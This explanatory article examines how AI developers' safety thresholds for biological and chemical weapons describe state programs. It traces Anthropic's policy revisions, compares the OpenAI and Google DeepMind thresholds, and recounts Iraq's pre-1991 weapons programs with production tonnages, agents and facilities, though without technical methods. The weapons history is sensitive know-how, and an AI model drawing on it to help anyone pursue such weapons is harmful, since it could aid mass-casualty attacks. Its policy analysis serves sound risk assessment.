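# Nascent or mature state weapons programs as the reference for biological and chemical AI thresholds

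## What a reference state is and why a threshold needs one

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety policies that list abilities they would consider dangerous in a model. Nearly every list includes help with biological or chemical weapons. Most of the danger levels they set for this ability concern help to people with little scientific training. Some of the higher levels concern help to experts, and the 2025 policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, extended to state weapons programs.

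A threshold based on how much a model helps a state weapons program must specify which program. A model that would transform the program of a country with a few dozen inexperienced scientists may add almost nothing to one whose staff have made such weapons for decades, so "substantial uplift to a state program" has no fixed meaning until someone describes the program. The *reference state* is the state program, real or hypothetical, whose gain from AI determines whether a model has crossed the threshold. It could be Iraq's program before 1991 or that of an imaginary country with a stated budget, staff and level of skill.

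### Thresholds, uplift and baselines

A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organization that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the large developers' industry body, discusses alternatives, including limits on training compute and limits on the risk itself. Training compute is easy to measure but tracks danger poorly, while risk would be the most direct measure if anybody could estimate it reliably. Capability thresholds fall between these two options. They are easier to test than risk, but because an ability causes harm only when somebody uses it, every such threshold rests on some assumption about the user.

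That assumption enters through *uplift*, which is what an actor can achieve with an AI system beyond what the same actor could achieve without it. In symbols:

$$\text{uplift} = R(\text{actor},\ \text{baseline} + \text{model}) - R(\text{actor},\ \text{baseline})$$

Here $R$ stands for whatever result matters, such as the chance that the actor succeeds within five years. Both terms depend on the actor, so a single model has a separate uplift for each possible user, whether a novice or a national laboratory.

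Researchers measure uplift by giving one group of people a model and another group only the internet, then comparing their performance. The results so far depend heavily on the task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a randomized study of 153 people in which models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. It also reviews another, on computer-based tasks, in which novices with a model were about four times as accurate as those without. There were still few public experiments in working laboratories at the end of 2025, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025).

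There is even less public evidence about states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of research on AI risks, notes that the relevant data are often classified, particularly data about states. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers lone actors and very small groups and leaves misuse by states to a separate analysis. Outsiders therefore have to assess uplift to a state from a description of its program, and their assessment can only be as accurate as that description.

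It is also unclear what counts as "substantial" uplift. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers describe uplift with words such as "significant" or "meaningful" without agreed definitions. For states, it is unclear even whether to measure the gain in relative or absolute terms. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but add that a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when it reaches people with specialist staff and advanced facilities. For example, if a model let a hypothetical small program finish two projects a year instead of one, and a large program 105 instead of 100, the small program's output would double while the large one's would rise by only 5%, even though the large program would gain five projects a year and the small one only one.

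The *baseline* is the tools and knowledge that the actor is assumed to have without the AI system being assessed. Developers have chosen different baselines. In the policies that the Frontier Model Forum compared, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI the tools of 2021, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available at the time. A fixed year helps reveal a large increase that builds up in small steps, which developers could miss if they compared each new model only with the previous year's models. But a fixed year becomes less realistic as the world changes.

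For a novice, most of the baseline is the public internet, which a developer can specify by naming a year, and the rest can be stated in a line. Anthropic did so for its lower threshold, where it assumed funding, up to a year of time and no specialized expertise at the start. A state's baseline is mostly its own scientists, its plants, its records of failed trials and perhaps its foreign advisers. Very little of that is online in any year, and it differs enormously from one state to the next. A threshold based on a state program therefore has to describe the program, because choosing between 2021 and 2023 settles almost nothing.

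### Knowledge that is not on paper

Much of that baseline is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people gain by practice and pass on by working together, and that written instructions convey poorly. For example, a recipe can tell a beginner to knead dough until it is smooth and elastic, but the beginner learns what that feels like only by handling dough, and learns faster alongside an experienced baker.

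Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that weapons programs hold their know-how in several places. Individuals have some of it, often without being aware of it. Teams have knowledge that no single member has in full, and it tends to be lost when the team breaks up. Some is also in the organization's working habits. Her evidence includes Soviet plants that received samples and extensive protocols but could not make the weapons until the original designers came to help on site.

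Others think AI has begun to lower this barrier. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* says that language models can substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience, but that physical obstacles remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a test in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

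Part of this dispute is about what "tacit knowledge" covers. Experts can put into words why an experiment failed, and models now give a good deal of this advice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that this is only one kind of tacit knowledge, and that a user without skill cannot tell good advice from bad. The virology result is evidence against any claim that models can't provide practical know-how at all. It is much weaker evidence about teams and organizations, which a long-running program has and a new one lacks, because a troubleshooting test does not measure them. In Ouagrham-Gormley's account, most covert programs begin with little or no relevant expertise and then organize themselves for secrecy in ways that slow learning.

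### The ladder of actors

Analysts usually arrange the possible users of a dangerous model on a ladder. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use four rungs for biological risk, which they adapted from earlier biosecurity work:

- a novice with a basic scientific education;
- a trained individual, at about the level of a master's degree;
- an expert team with doctorates and access to a laboratory;
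- a state program.

The rungs are very unevenly spaced. A master's degree moves a person from the first rung to the second, while every state program, past or present, shares the fourth. Anterola and colleagues model a biological attack as a chain of stages and multiply the chances of getting through each one, which depend on the actor's rung. Because all states share one rung, the model would give a program in its second year the same chances as one in its fortieth. This simplification matters little for their paper, which is mainly about a minimum standard for the lower rungs, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to set a threshold at the top.

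State biological weapons programs have varied widely in size and capability. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count about two dozen countries with organized programs since the start of the twentieth century, with no more than ten active at any one time. Most of these programs had fewer than 100 people and never possessed effective weapons. The Soviet program, by contrast, employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades. Only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have developed the means for large-scale use.

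These figures are hard to reconcile with the common assumption that a state starts from a high level. By headcount, the typical biological program was much closer to the expert team on the third rung than to the Soviet effort. Headcount does understate a state's resources, since a government can recruit from its universities, pay for years of failure and protect its scientists from the police. A program may also stay small by choice. Cross and Carus point out that most programs after the Second World War belonged to intelligence and security services and aimed at assassination. Such a program would make a poor reference for a threshold about mass casualties, even if it has little expertise. A reference state therefore needs a stated aim as well as a stated level of skill.

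### Four stages of maturity

The four stages below divide the top rung to make programs within it easier to compare. They are this reference's own and do not come from any developer's policy.

| Stage | What the program has | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Organized research | A decision to proceed, staff, a budget and somewhere to work | Output that it can count on |
| 2. Reliable production | The ability to make an agent repeatedly, in the quantity and quality it wants | A weapon that its users could depend on |
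| 3. Usable weapons | Weapons that its forces could use with reasonable confidence in the result | The depth to replace staff, suppliers and stocks when it loses them |
| 4. Sustained capability with continuing development | Experienced staff, steady production over many years and work on improved weapons | Little that is basic; its remaining problems are at the edge of what anyone can do |

A *nascent program* has begun organized work but lacks reliable production or usable weapons, which places it at stage 1 or 2. A *mature program* has experienced staff, reliable production and usable weapons. Every stage 4 program is mature, and so is a stage 3 program if its own staff, not just a foreign adviser, have the experience.

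A stage applies to one domain at one date, not to a country as a whole. The same government can be mature in chemistry, with usable chemical weapons in its depots, and nascent in biology, with an effort still in the laboratory. One AI model could then be nearly useless to its chemical weapons scientists but valuable to its biological weapons scientists.

The date matters because programs can also lose capability. Teams disperse and take their shared knowledge with them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites Iraq and the Soviet Union among the cases in which the prospect of an inspection could make a program pause work or move its equipment. A state that reached stage 3 may need years to reach it again, even if all its documents survive.

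Placing a program on the scale takes judgment and, if the program is still secret, a good deal of guesswork. Western governments overrated German biological work during the Second World War and, as Cross and Carus recount, grossly underrated the Soviet program near the end of the Cold War. A program whose records have since come to light is therefore a much more reliable reference than one that intelligence agencies are still trying to assess.

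### Chemical and biological programs

Developers often cover chemical and biological weapons with a single threshold, but the two kinds of program tend to run into different obstacles. Because a chemical agent does not multiply, its effect depends on how much of it a state has made, and making enough for a war takes industrial plants, engineers and a steady supply of materials. With living agents, which multiply, quantity matters less and specialized laboratory skill matters more. Living agents are also sensitive to handling and to changes in their surroundings. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, even the American and Soviet programs sometimes had contamination problems they could not overcome.

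This difference is only one of emphasis, since chemists also rely on tacit knowledge and a large biological program also needs factories. Toxins fall somewhere in between because organisms produce them but they cannot reproduce, although lawyers and historians normally count them as biological weapons. The difference still directly affects uplift, because a model can supply information, reasoning and advice but not raw materials. Two programs at the same stage could gain very different amounts from a model if one is short of materials and the other is short of skilled biologists.

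The plausible worst cases also differ greatly in size. A chemical weapon can kill many people where it lands, but its effects do not pass from one victim to the next. A contagious pathogen could infect people far from any attack, and the toll could in principle reach that of a pandemic. Many biological agents, such as anthrax, do not spread this way, so the gap is widest only for those that do. Meta's policy makes a similar distinction. In the text that METR reproduces, the lowest of Meta's three danger levels covers both kinds of weapon, and the two higher levels mention only biological weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that senior American officials and advisers surveyed by the researcher Amy Smithson also rated the biological threat well above the chemical one, though these ratings are opinions rather than measurements of damage.

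A state may not want the worst case. Cross and Carus think the uncontrolled spread of COVID-19 has probably made governments less willing to release a contagious agent on a large scale. A developer may still reasonably plan for such a release. But a threshold that requires pandemic-scale damage will in practice exclude chemical programs, however mature, while one that requires only a substantial gain to the program will include them.

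## How developers' thresholds have described state programs

Anthropic added state weapons programs to its danger thresholds in March 2025 and removed them about eleven months later. The comparable thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not mention states. A developer decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by comparing what it knows about the model with the threshold's short written definition, so changing "state program" to "team", or "help" to "substitute", can change whether the same model crosses it.

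### CBRN-4 and the moderately resourced state

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective March 31, 2025, had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The lower, CBRN-3, concerned a model that could help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher, CBRN-4, concerned a model that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)".

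Anthropic gave three examples of such uplift: designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, and dramatically lowering technical barriers. These examples suit programs at different stages. A model can accelerate existing processes only in a program that already has them, which suggests stage 2 or later. Lower technical barriers matter most at stage 1, while novel design mainly interests scientists who have already mastered the known weapons. The main text of CBRN-4 therefore did not specify whether the program was nascent or mature.

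In an appendix, Anthropic came closer to choosing between nascent and mature programs. It provisionally defined CBRN-4 as the ability to lift a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists until it could "approximate the capabilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". The entry-level biologists who receive the help resemble a nascent program, and the mature program is only the standard they have to reach. A model that greatly helped a mature program would not meet the definition, because that program's staff are already at the standard.

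The appendix's test was also stricter than the main text's. If the new team scored 10 on some scale of capability and the world-class team scored 100, a model that raised the new team to 50 would multiply its capability by five. Most people would call that substantial uplift, but 50 does not approximate 100. Anthropic did not explain which test would decide such a case.

The definition covered only biology, although the threshold covered four kinds of weapon. A chemical weapons program therefore counted under the main text, but the policy didn't define how much a model had to help one to reach the threshold. Testing seems to have had the same emphasis on biology. A published summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the testing and safety report released with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, describes the threat models at both levels as focused on biological risks. Neither the threshold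 nor its definition gave a budget, a headcount or an example of a country to show what "moderately resourced" meant.

Anthropic expected that crossing CBRN-4 would require ASL-4, its fourth level of safeguards, which it had not yet specified in detail. In the same table, it described ASL-4 security as protection against model theft by state-level adversaries. This pairing makes sense because a state whose weapons program would benefit from a model has a reason to steal it. Anthropic left CBRN-4 unchanged in version 2.2, issued in May 2025.

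### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the CBRN thresholds with two that cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's system cards call them CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. In version 3.0, a model crossed CB-2 if it could "significantly help threat actors" obtain and use weapons whose potential damage went "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The policy's example of a threat actor was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams".

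The new text kept the phrase "moderately resourced" but applied it to teams. A state program is still a threat actor in the ordinary sense, and the new text did not exclude one, but a terrorist group that had recruited some scientists would now qualify too. The new text also added a requirement about harm. In 2025, a model could meet the threshold by raising a program's capability, whatever the program then did with that capability.

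Anthropic's policy still mentions states in connection with a separate threshold, which covers AI that could dramatically accelerate "large, top-tier teams of human researchers" in fields that affect international security, including weapons development. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is the closest the policy comes to a threshold for mature programs, where a model would speed up the work of a large, experienced staff. For now, however, Anthropic's evaluations for this threshold cover only AI research, not weapons development.

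On paper, crossing the higher threshold, CB-2, also obliges Anthropic to do less than crossing CBRN-4 would have done, although ASL-4 was never more than an outline. Anthropic's own plan for CB-2 is to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, and share ideas for early detection with policymakers. Protection against well-resourced and well-staffed attackers, roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels, appears only in its recommendations to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

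### Why Anthropic changed the text again

The February wording lasted three months. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that, if the threshold was taken "at face value", Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to people working on novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic considered this a very literal reading that did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the text.

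The phrase "significantly help" was too broad. A model that saves an expert team several weeks of reading has significantly helped it, even if the team is still far from building a weapon, so any good research assistant crosses the threshold.

Anthropic made the revision in version 3.3, effective May 26, 2026. Anthropic (2026) said on its policy updates page that the new text would better track the threat model of concern. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, made five other changes but kept the new definition of CB-2. Version 3.4 appears to be the latest as of early October 2026.

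| Version | Who receives the help | How much help | How much harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | Moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | Substantial uplift to weapons development | No minimum |
| 3.0 to 3.2 (February to April 2026) | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced expert-backed teams | Significant help | Far beyond COVID-19 |
| 3.3 and 3.4 (since May 2026) | A well-resourced team | Substitution for scarce human expertise | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

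In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, released two days after version 3.3, Anthropic called the change a clarification of its original intent. It believed its earlier arguments for placing models below the threshold would work equally well under the new definition.

That may be a fair account of Anthropic's intentions, and the Opus 4.7 card shows that the company rejected the literal reading before it changed the text. But the revision changed the substance of the published standard. It lowered the required harm from far beyond that of COVID-19 to a comparable level, and it raised the required help. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, according to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The same models therefore seem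 to meet the old requirement for help but not the new one. Outsiders can check a model only against the published text, so for them the revision was more than a clarification.

The change matters particularly for states because the definition no longer includes acceleration. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 offered limited uplift to actors who could not already develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up the work of those with existing expertise. That uncertainty would have been central to the decision in 2025, when "substantially accelerating existing processes" was one of the listed ways to cross CBRN-4, but it is hardly relevant under the current definition. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi (2026) made a broader criticism. He thought models substituting for scarce experts was a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering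 no others.

Acceleration may still matter in practice. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, and *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of that finding, describes the assessment as covering whether models can substitute for expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them. The reviewers also urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 ones, and it later placed Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2 as well.

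### The current definition, clause by clause

Under version 3.4, a model crosses CB-2 when it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic restates this as a well-resourced team being able to use the model to do the whole job, from designing an agent to deploying it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have needed. Most of the detail is in footnotes, and the figures for money, specialists and the baseline are examples rather than firm limits.

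The team looks very much like a nascent program. Anthropic's example is a program with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from the world's top universities. Assuming one person costs $100,000 a year including equipment, $5 million would pay for 50 people for a year. That is within the range of most historical biological programs, which Cross and Carus found had fewer than 100 people. A few million dollars is a small sum for a government, so "well-resourced" is a generous label by that standard. The example also has no government behind it, so it lacks the advantages that a state has even when its program is new.

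The clause about specialists excludes mature programs. Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds of these specialists in the world. A program that already employs several doesn't need a model to replace one. It already performs well without the model, so its uplift under this clause is close to zero. The clause fits a nascent program well, because such a program would normally employ none.

Here the current text is less demanding than the 2025 appendix, which required the new team to approximate a whole world-class program. The model now needs to replace only one expert. But if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that much of the know-how in a weapons program belongs to teams and organizations, the new team might fail even with a model that could answer every question as well as the best specialist. Such a model would satisfy the first sentence of Anthropic's definition, about substituting for expertise,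 but not the second, about the team completing the job. The definition treats these as the same level of AI ability, though for a nascent program they could be very different.

The requirement to complete the whole job is also demanding for a new program, which has to get from organized research (stage 1) to a usable weapon (stage 3). A model that solved a state's production problems but left it without a dependable weapon would move the program from stage 1 to stage 2. That would be serious for the state's neighbors, but it would not count toward CB-2.

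The word "novel" in CB-2 probably excludes more nascent programs than any other part of the definition. A new program would likely start with weapons that other states have already made, because those are known to work. CB-1 covers known weapons, but only for users with a basic technical background. Neither threshold therefore covers a state team of PhDs working on a known agent.

CB-1's safeguards on what a model will tell its users mostly cover this team too, since a model that can help an undergraduate should also be able to help a PhD. Anthropic already applies those safeguards to its strongest models. CB-1 covers the team less well on security, because the safeguards Anthropic recommends at that level are meant to stop individuals, fairly small teams and opportunistic thieves. A state that wanted help with a known weapon could try to steal the model, and Anthropic recommends protection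 against attackers that capable only at CB-2 and above.

The baseline makes little difference here. Anthropic compares the team with one that has access only to the best AI models of 2023, but whether a state program already has a specialist matters far more, and the clause about recruiting one covers that.

### Whether a chemical program could meet the harm clause

CB-2 covers weapons that could cause harm comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse. Governments have reported more than seven million deaths from COVID-19, and estimates of the true toll are considerably higher. Because chemical agents are not contagious, a state would need many attacks to kill that many people. Killing seven million would take 1,400 attacks if each killed 5,000 people, or 140 if a novel agent made each attack ten times as deadly.

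A state that could carry out 140 attacks on that scale would have large stocks, reliable production and armed forces trained to use the weapons. Its program would be mature and have its own experts, so the clause about specialists would exclude it. A nascent chemical program might well lack a specialist, but it could not cause anywhere near the required harm. Together, the two clauses exclude every realistic chemical program from the threshold.

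The harm clause is more naturally read as covering only damage done by the weapon itself. "Consequences" could include more than deaths, since COVID-19 also closed schools and borders, and a chemical attack on a capital might start a war that did more damage than a pandemic. But if such indirect effects count, the clause excludes almost nothing, because a conventional attack might start the same war.

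Anthropic's testing is consistent with this. The two automated tests it listed under novel weapons for Opus 4.8 were both biological. It ran no dedicated chemical red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous help out of a model, and relied instead on the results for the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Chemical experts who tested that model found it good at pulling together published literature, which would save an attacker time, but it sometimes made errors that would lead to failure. Anthropic still monitors its models for chemical misuse and blocks the most dangerous content. Those precautions don't depend on CB-2, where the word "chemical" now has very little effect. The word had considerably more effect in the main text of CBRN-4, because a chemical program could count under that threshold without threatening anything like a pandemic.

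### OpenAI's Critical level and Google DeepMind's single level

Anterola and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's threshold wording from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025, both of which they treated as current in July 2026. OpenAI has two levels for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches the lower level, High, if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. It reaches Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" or complete the full cycle of engineering or synthesis "without human intervention".

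The first route to Critical resembles CB-2 but has fewer conditions. It does not specify a budget or quantify the harm, and it requires only an expert. A nascent state program with competent scientists would fit, as would a university laboratory. A mature program fits poorly because a model cannot enable the program's experts to do what they can already do, though it might enable them to do something nobody has done.

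Anthropic's text has no equivalent of the second route, which does not mention a user. If a model could do all the work itself, the skill of the laboratory's owners would hardly matter, and a developer could test for this without choosing a reference state. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI had not yet turned the Critical level into a concrete test in its published evaluations, although the GPT-5.5 system card presents its biological tests as a way to rule that level out.

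OpenAI's High level covers people with low skill working on known weapons, and the first route to its Critical level covers highly skilled people working on novel ones. As with Anthropic's levels, neither covers skilled people working on known weapons, which is what most young state programs would consist of.

Google DeepMind has one level for CBRN weapons. A model reaches it by giving "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in certain reference scenarios, resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The wording does not distinguish novices from experts or known weapons from novel ones, so it has no gap of this kind. However, the word "medium" is ambiguous. Anterola and colleagues take the phrase to imply roughly the same expertise as the lower levels of the other two companies, but in 2025 Anthropic used a nearly equivalent term, "moderately resourced", for state programs. If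 Google DeepMind meant it in that sense, its single level would cover a nascent state program pursuing a known weapon, which none of the other current thresholds clearly does. The threshold text does not settle which meaning is intended; that depends on the reference scenarios behind it.

### Do states lie above these thresholds?

Anterola and colleagues think state programs are beyond the scope of both CB-2 and Critical. They match both thresholds to their third rung, an expert team with doctorates and a laboratory. They imagine the state program on their fourth rung with a novel agent and a weaponized means of delivery, and they find no equivalent at Google DeepMind. They worked from version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, although their paper is dated eight weeks after version 3.3 took effect.

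This reading only partly fits Anthropic's 2025 text. Anthropic explicitly named state programs in CBRN-4, so the threshold covered them. But the team in the appendix has the skills of entry-level PhD biologists, which puts it on the third rung. CBRN-4 measured a rise from the third rung to the fourth, and Anthropic called the team starting on the third rung a state program too. Anterola and colleagues put every state on the top rung, which leaves no place for such a team.

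The current text, version 3.4, gives a similar result. A state with a few million dollars and some recent graduates matches the team it describes almost exactly. Anthropic says it has realistic threat actors in mind, and it does not exclude governments. A state with decades of experience falls outside the threshold because it has its own specialists. The claim that states exceed CB-2 is therefore true of mature programs but not of nascent ones, at least those that want a novel biological weapon.

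The paper aims to find a common minimum standard, so a more charitable reading is that a threshold set at the third rung might also protect against the fourth. This would hold if models always became useful to an expert team before they became useful to a state. That order is plausible for a nascent program, which has much the same needs as an expert team, but doubtful for a mature one. A model could save an experienced weapons laboratory months of work while still being too unreliable to replace the specialist that a new team lacks. Anthropic was uncertain about this kind of help from Opus 4.8 to actors with existing expertise. If a model did help in this way, the mature program would gain first, and its gain would not trigger CB-2 or the first route to Critical.

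## Iraq's chemical and biological programs before 1991

By January 1991, Iraq had been making chemical weapons for almost ten years and had used about 100,000 of them. Its oldest biological weapons were a few months old. An official who had headed the chemical program helped start the biological one. Iraq shows how much two programs within one state can differ.

Outsiders know an unusual amount about both programs because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up these weapons and created an inspection body, UNSCOM, which UNMOVIC replaced in 1999. The inspectors' broadest public account is UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country again and interviewed many of the scientists. Its findings on chemical weapons are in the report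 of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence (2004), and those on biological weapons are in a companion chapter, *Biological Warfare*.

Most of the figures come from Iraq, which destroyed many of its records and did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995. In a 1999 report, UNSCOM, the United Nations inspection body, warned that it had not verified every total Iraq declared. According to *Iraq Biological Overview*, a profile by NTI, a nonprofit focused on weapons of mass destruction, the inspectors suspected that Iraq had made two to four times as much biological agent as it declared. The chemical totals are also hard to check, because Iraq used up most of its output in its war with Iran.

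### A shared false start

In the 1960s, the Iraqi army began sending young officers abroad to learn about chemical and biological warfare. One of them, Nizar al-Attar, took courses at Fort McClellan in the United States. He later headed the chemical program and brought biological work into it. The army formed a Chemical Corps in 1964, and in 1971 its officers got permission to set up a laboratory near Baghdad. In *Biological Warfare*, the Iraq Survey Group describes this first attempt as an amateur affair that soon failed.

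The intelligence service took over in 1974. It founded a research institute, Al-Hazen ibn al-Haitham, whose work included chemical and biological weapons. The institute nominally belonged to the ministry of higher education and paid for its staff to take doctorates abroad. Nine scientists from three ministries led the biological work, which soon had its own research center at Salman Pak, near Baghdad. In 1975, the institute also began building four chemical plants in the desert near Samarra.

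Neither effort produced a weapon. UNMOVIC describes the biological work of these years as general research on micro-organisms, many of which had no traditional link to warfare, while the Iraq Survey Group considers it an offensive program from the start. UNMOVIC also reports that the chemists made progress toward batches of tens of kilograms, but the Iraq Survey Group says the institute made only a few grams at a time.

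The institute closed after a government investigation in 1978 found academic and financial fraud, some of it connected with a supposed influenza weapon. The authorities arrested several researchers, and construction near Samarra stopped. But according to the Iraq Survey Group, scientists the institute had trained became the core of both later programs. The chemists resumed work almost immediately, while the biologists did little of significance until the mid-1980s.

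### The growth of the chemical program

Iraq went to war with Iran in 1980 and was soon heavily outnumbered. On June 8, 1981, the defense ministry launched Project 922, a program to make chemical weapons on an industrial scale. It operated as the State Establishment for Pesticide Production, a name that gave foreign suppliers a believable reason to deal with it. The government let it keep its own accounts, borrow money, import what it needed and recruit scientists. UNMOVIC's full compendium puts the cost of the chemical program at hundreds of millions of dollars.

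The program made its first product within months, and Iraq declared about 10 tons of mustard, an agent that blisters the skin and damages the lungs, for 1981. This speed is a little misleading, because the program had inherited the Chemical Corps' experience from the 1970s and its laboratory, which dated from 1971, ten years before the first tons were produced.

Iraq filled a few weapons in 1981 and 1982. The earliest attack listed by the Special Advisor to the DCI took place in August 1983, about 26 months after the project began. In 1984, Iraq used tabun against Iranian forces and became the first country to use a nerve agent on the battlefield. The table totals the amount of each agent that Iraq declared, as published by UNMOVIC.

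| Year | Agent produced (metric tons) | Agent loaded into weapons (metric tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 10 | Unknown, probably little |
| 1982 | 75 | Unknown, probably little |
| 1983 | 150 | 63 |
| 1984 | 305 | 247 |
| 1985 | 450 | 345 |
| 1986 | 470 | 324 |
| 1987 | About 1,110 | 1,174 |
| 1988 | About 890 | 917 |
| 1989 | No bulk production | No large-scale loading |
| 1990 | About 400 | 249 |

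Iraq's chemical program could not have grown this fast without foreign help. West German companies supervised the construction of its main site near Samarra, later called the Muthanna State Establishment. The Special Advisor to the DCI considered it the most modern and best-planned chemical weapons facility in the world at the time. Foreign contractors designed most of the production plants, though not specifically for weapons, and foreign suppliers provided most of the equipment and about 95% of the raw chemicals. UNMOVIC identified more than 200 important foreign suppliers across the chemical, biological and missile programs, only some of which knew what Iraq was doing.

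Iraq also bought tens of thousands of shells and bomb casings abroad before it learned to make its own. Its army needed no special chemical units, because ordinary units received the weapons when ordered to use them.

Staff numbers are less certain. UNMOVIC counted more than 2,000 managers, scientists, engineers and technicians across the chemical, biological and missile programs but did not break the total down by program. The core of the chemical program was much smaller. The Iraq Survey Group had a list of about 200 names when it looked for the program's former scientists after 2003, and it considered about 60 of them key experts.

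### Chemical weapons in use

Iraq used almost two-thirds of its chemical weapons in the last 18 months of the war, which fits the jump in production in 1987. Seven UN missions documented repeated use before the war ended in August 1988. The Special Advisor to the DCI lists an attack at al-Faw in February 1986 that caused 8,000 to 10,000 Iranian casualties. In March 1988, Iraq attacked the town of Halabja and the surrounding Kurdish area with mustard and nerve agents, killing or injuring thousands of Kurds and Iranians, many of them civilians. In 1991, Iraq used nerve agent again, against a Shi'a uprising in the south.

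Both Iraq and the Iraq Survey Group believed that chemical weapons had helped stop Iran's massed infantry attacks. Impurities made Iraq's nerve agents unstable, a problem it never fully solved, so neither the bulk agent nor the filled weapons kept for long. This hardly mattered during the war, because Iraq used its agents about as fast as it made them.

Shelf life mattered much more after August 1988, when Iraq wanted a reserve that would deter its enemies for years. Muthanna stopped making agents in bulk and made civilian goods such as shampoo and disinfectant, while its researchers worked on making agents purer and longer-lasting. They also worked on VX, a more powerful nerve agent. Iraq at first told UNSCOM that this had been only laboratory research, then admitted in 1996 that it had made 3.9 tons.

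In a speech on April 2, 1990, Saddam Hussein claimed that Iraq had an advanced type of nerve-agent weapon. The claim surprised the scientists at Muthanna, who restarted production within a month. By August, Iraq had deployed 1,000 bombs of the new type and 50 chemical missile warheads.

Iraq declared it still had about 28,500 chemical munitions in January 1991. UNMOVIC thought any mustard left from these stocks might still be fairly pure in 2006, while other munitions would contain little more than residues. "Persistent quality problems" therefore fairly describes the nerve agents, but less so the mustard, which made up about three-quarters of the chemical agent Iraq produced.

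### The biological program starts again

Accounts differ on when and how the biological program restarted. According to UNMOVIC, in 1983 the head of the chemical program expressed interest, but nothing practical happened until a small group formed at Muthanna in 1985. The Iraq Survey Group puts the restart in 1984. It also describes a proposal that Nassir al-Hindawi, one of Iraq's leading microbiologists, sent to Saddam's office after the war with Iran began.

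Rihab Taha, who had just finished a doctorate in Britain, led the technical work. She told the Iraq Survey Group that al-Attar had said he wanted something to put in a bomb, not "research to put on a shelf". Her team began with the published literature and with cultures and basic equipment from foreign suppliers, and borrowed laboratories from the chemical program. The two main agents were anthrax and botulinum toxin.

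By 1987, the chemical program's managers no longer thought the growing biological group belonged at Muthanna, and the group moved to the Technical Research Centre at Salman Pak. The centre was part of the security services and answered to Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. The group received more staff and equipment there, produced its agents on a small scale and, in early 1988, began field trials with munitions from the chemical program.

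Iraq then built a dedicated factory, Al Hakam, in the desert between March and December 1988. It used no foreign contractors, because their presence near Samarra had exposed the chemical program. Al Hakam began making botulinum toxin early in 1989 and anthrax in 1990, according to UNMOVIC, although the Iraq Survey Group dates the first production there to 1988.

The biological program cost much less than the chemical program. UNMOVIC estimated its cost at probably tens of millions of dollars. No separate figure for its staff is public, so it is hard to say whether it was as small as most of the programs that Cross and Carus counted, but it certainly depended on a few individuals. The Iraq Survey Group's *Biological Warfare* treats the program's history as mainly a story of key experts, and only secondarily of buildings and equipment.

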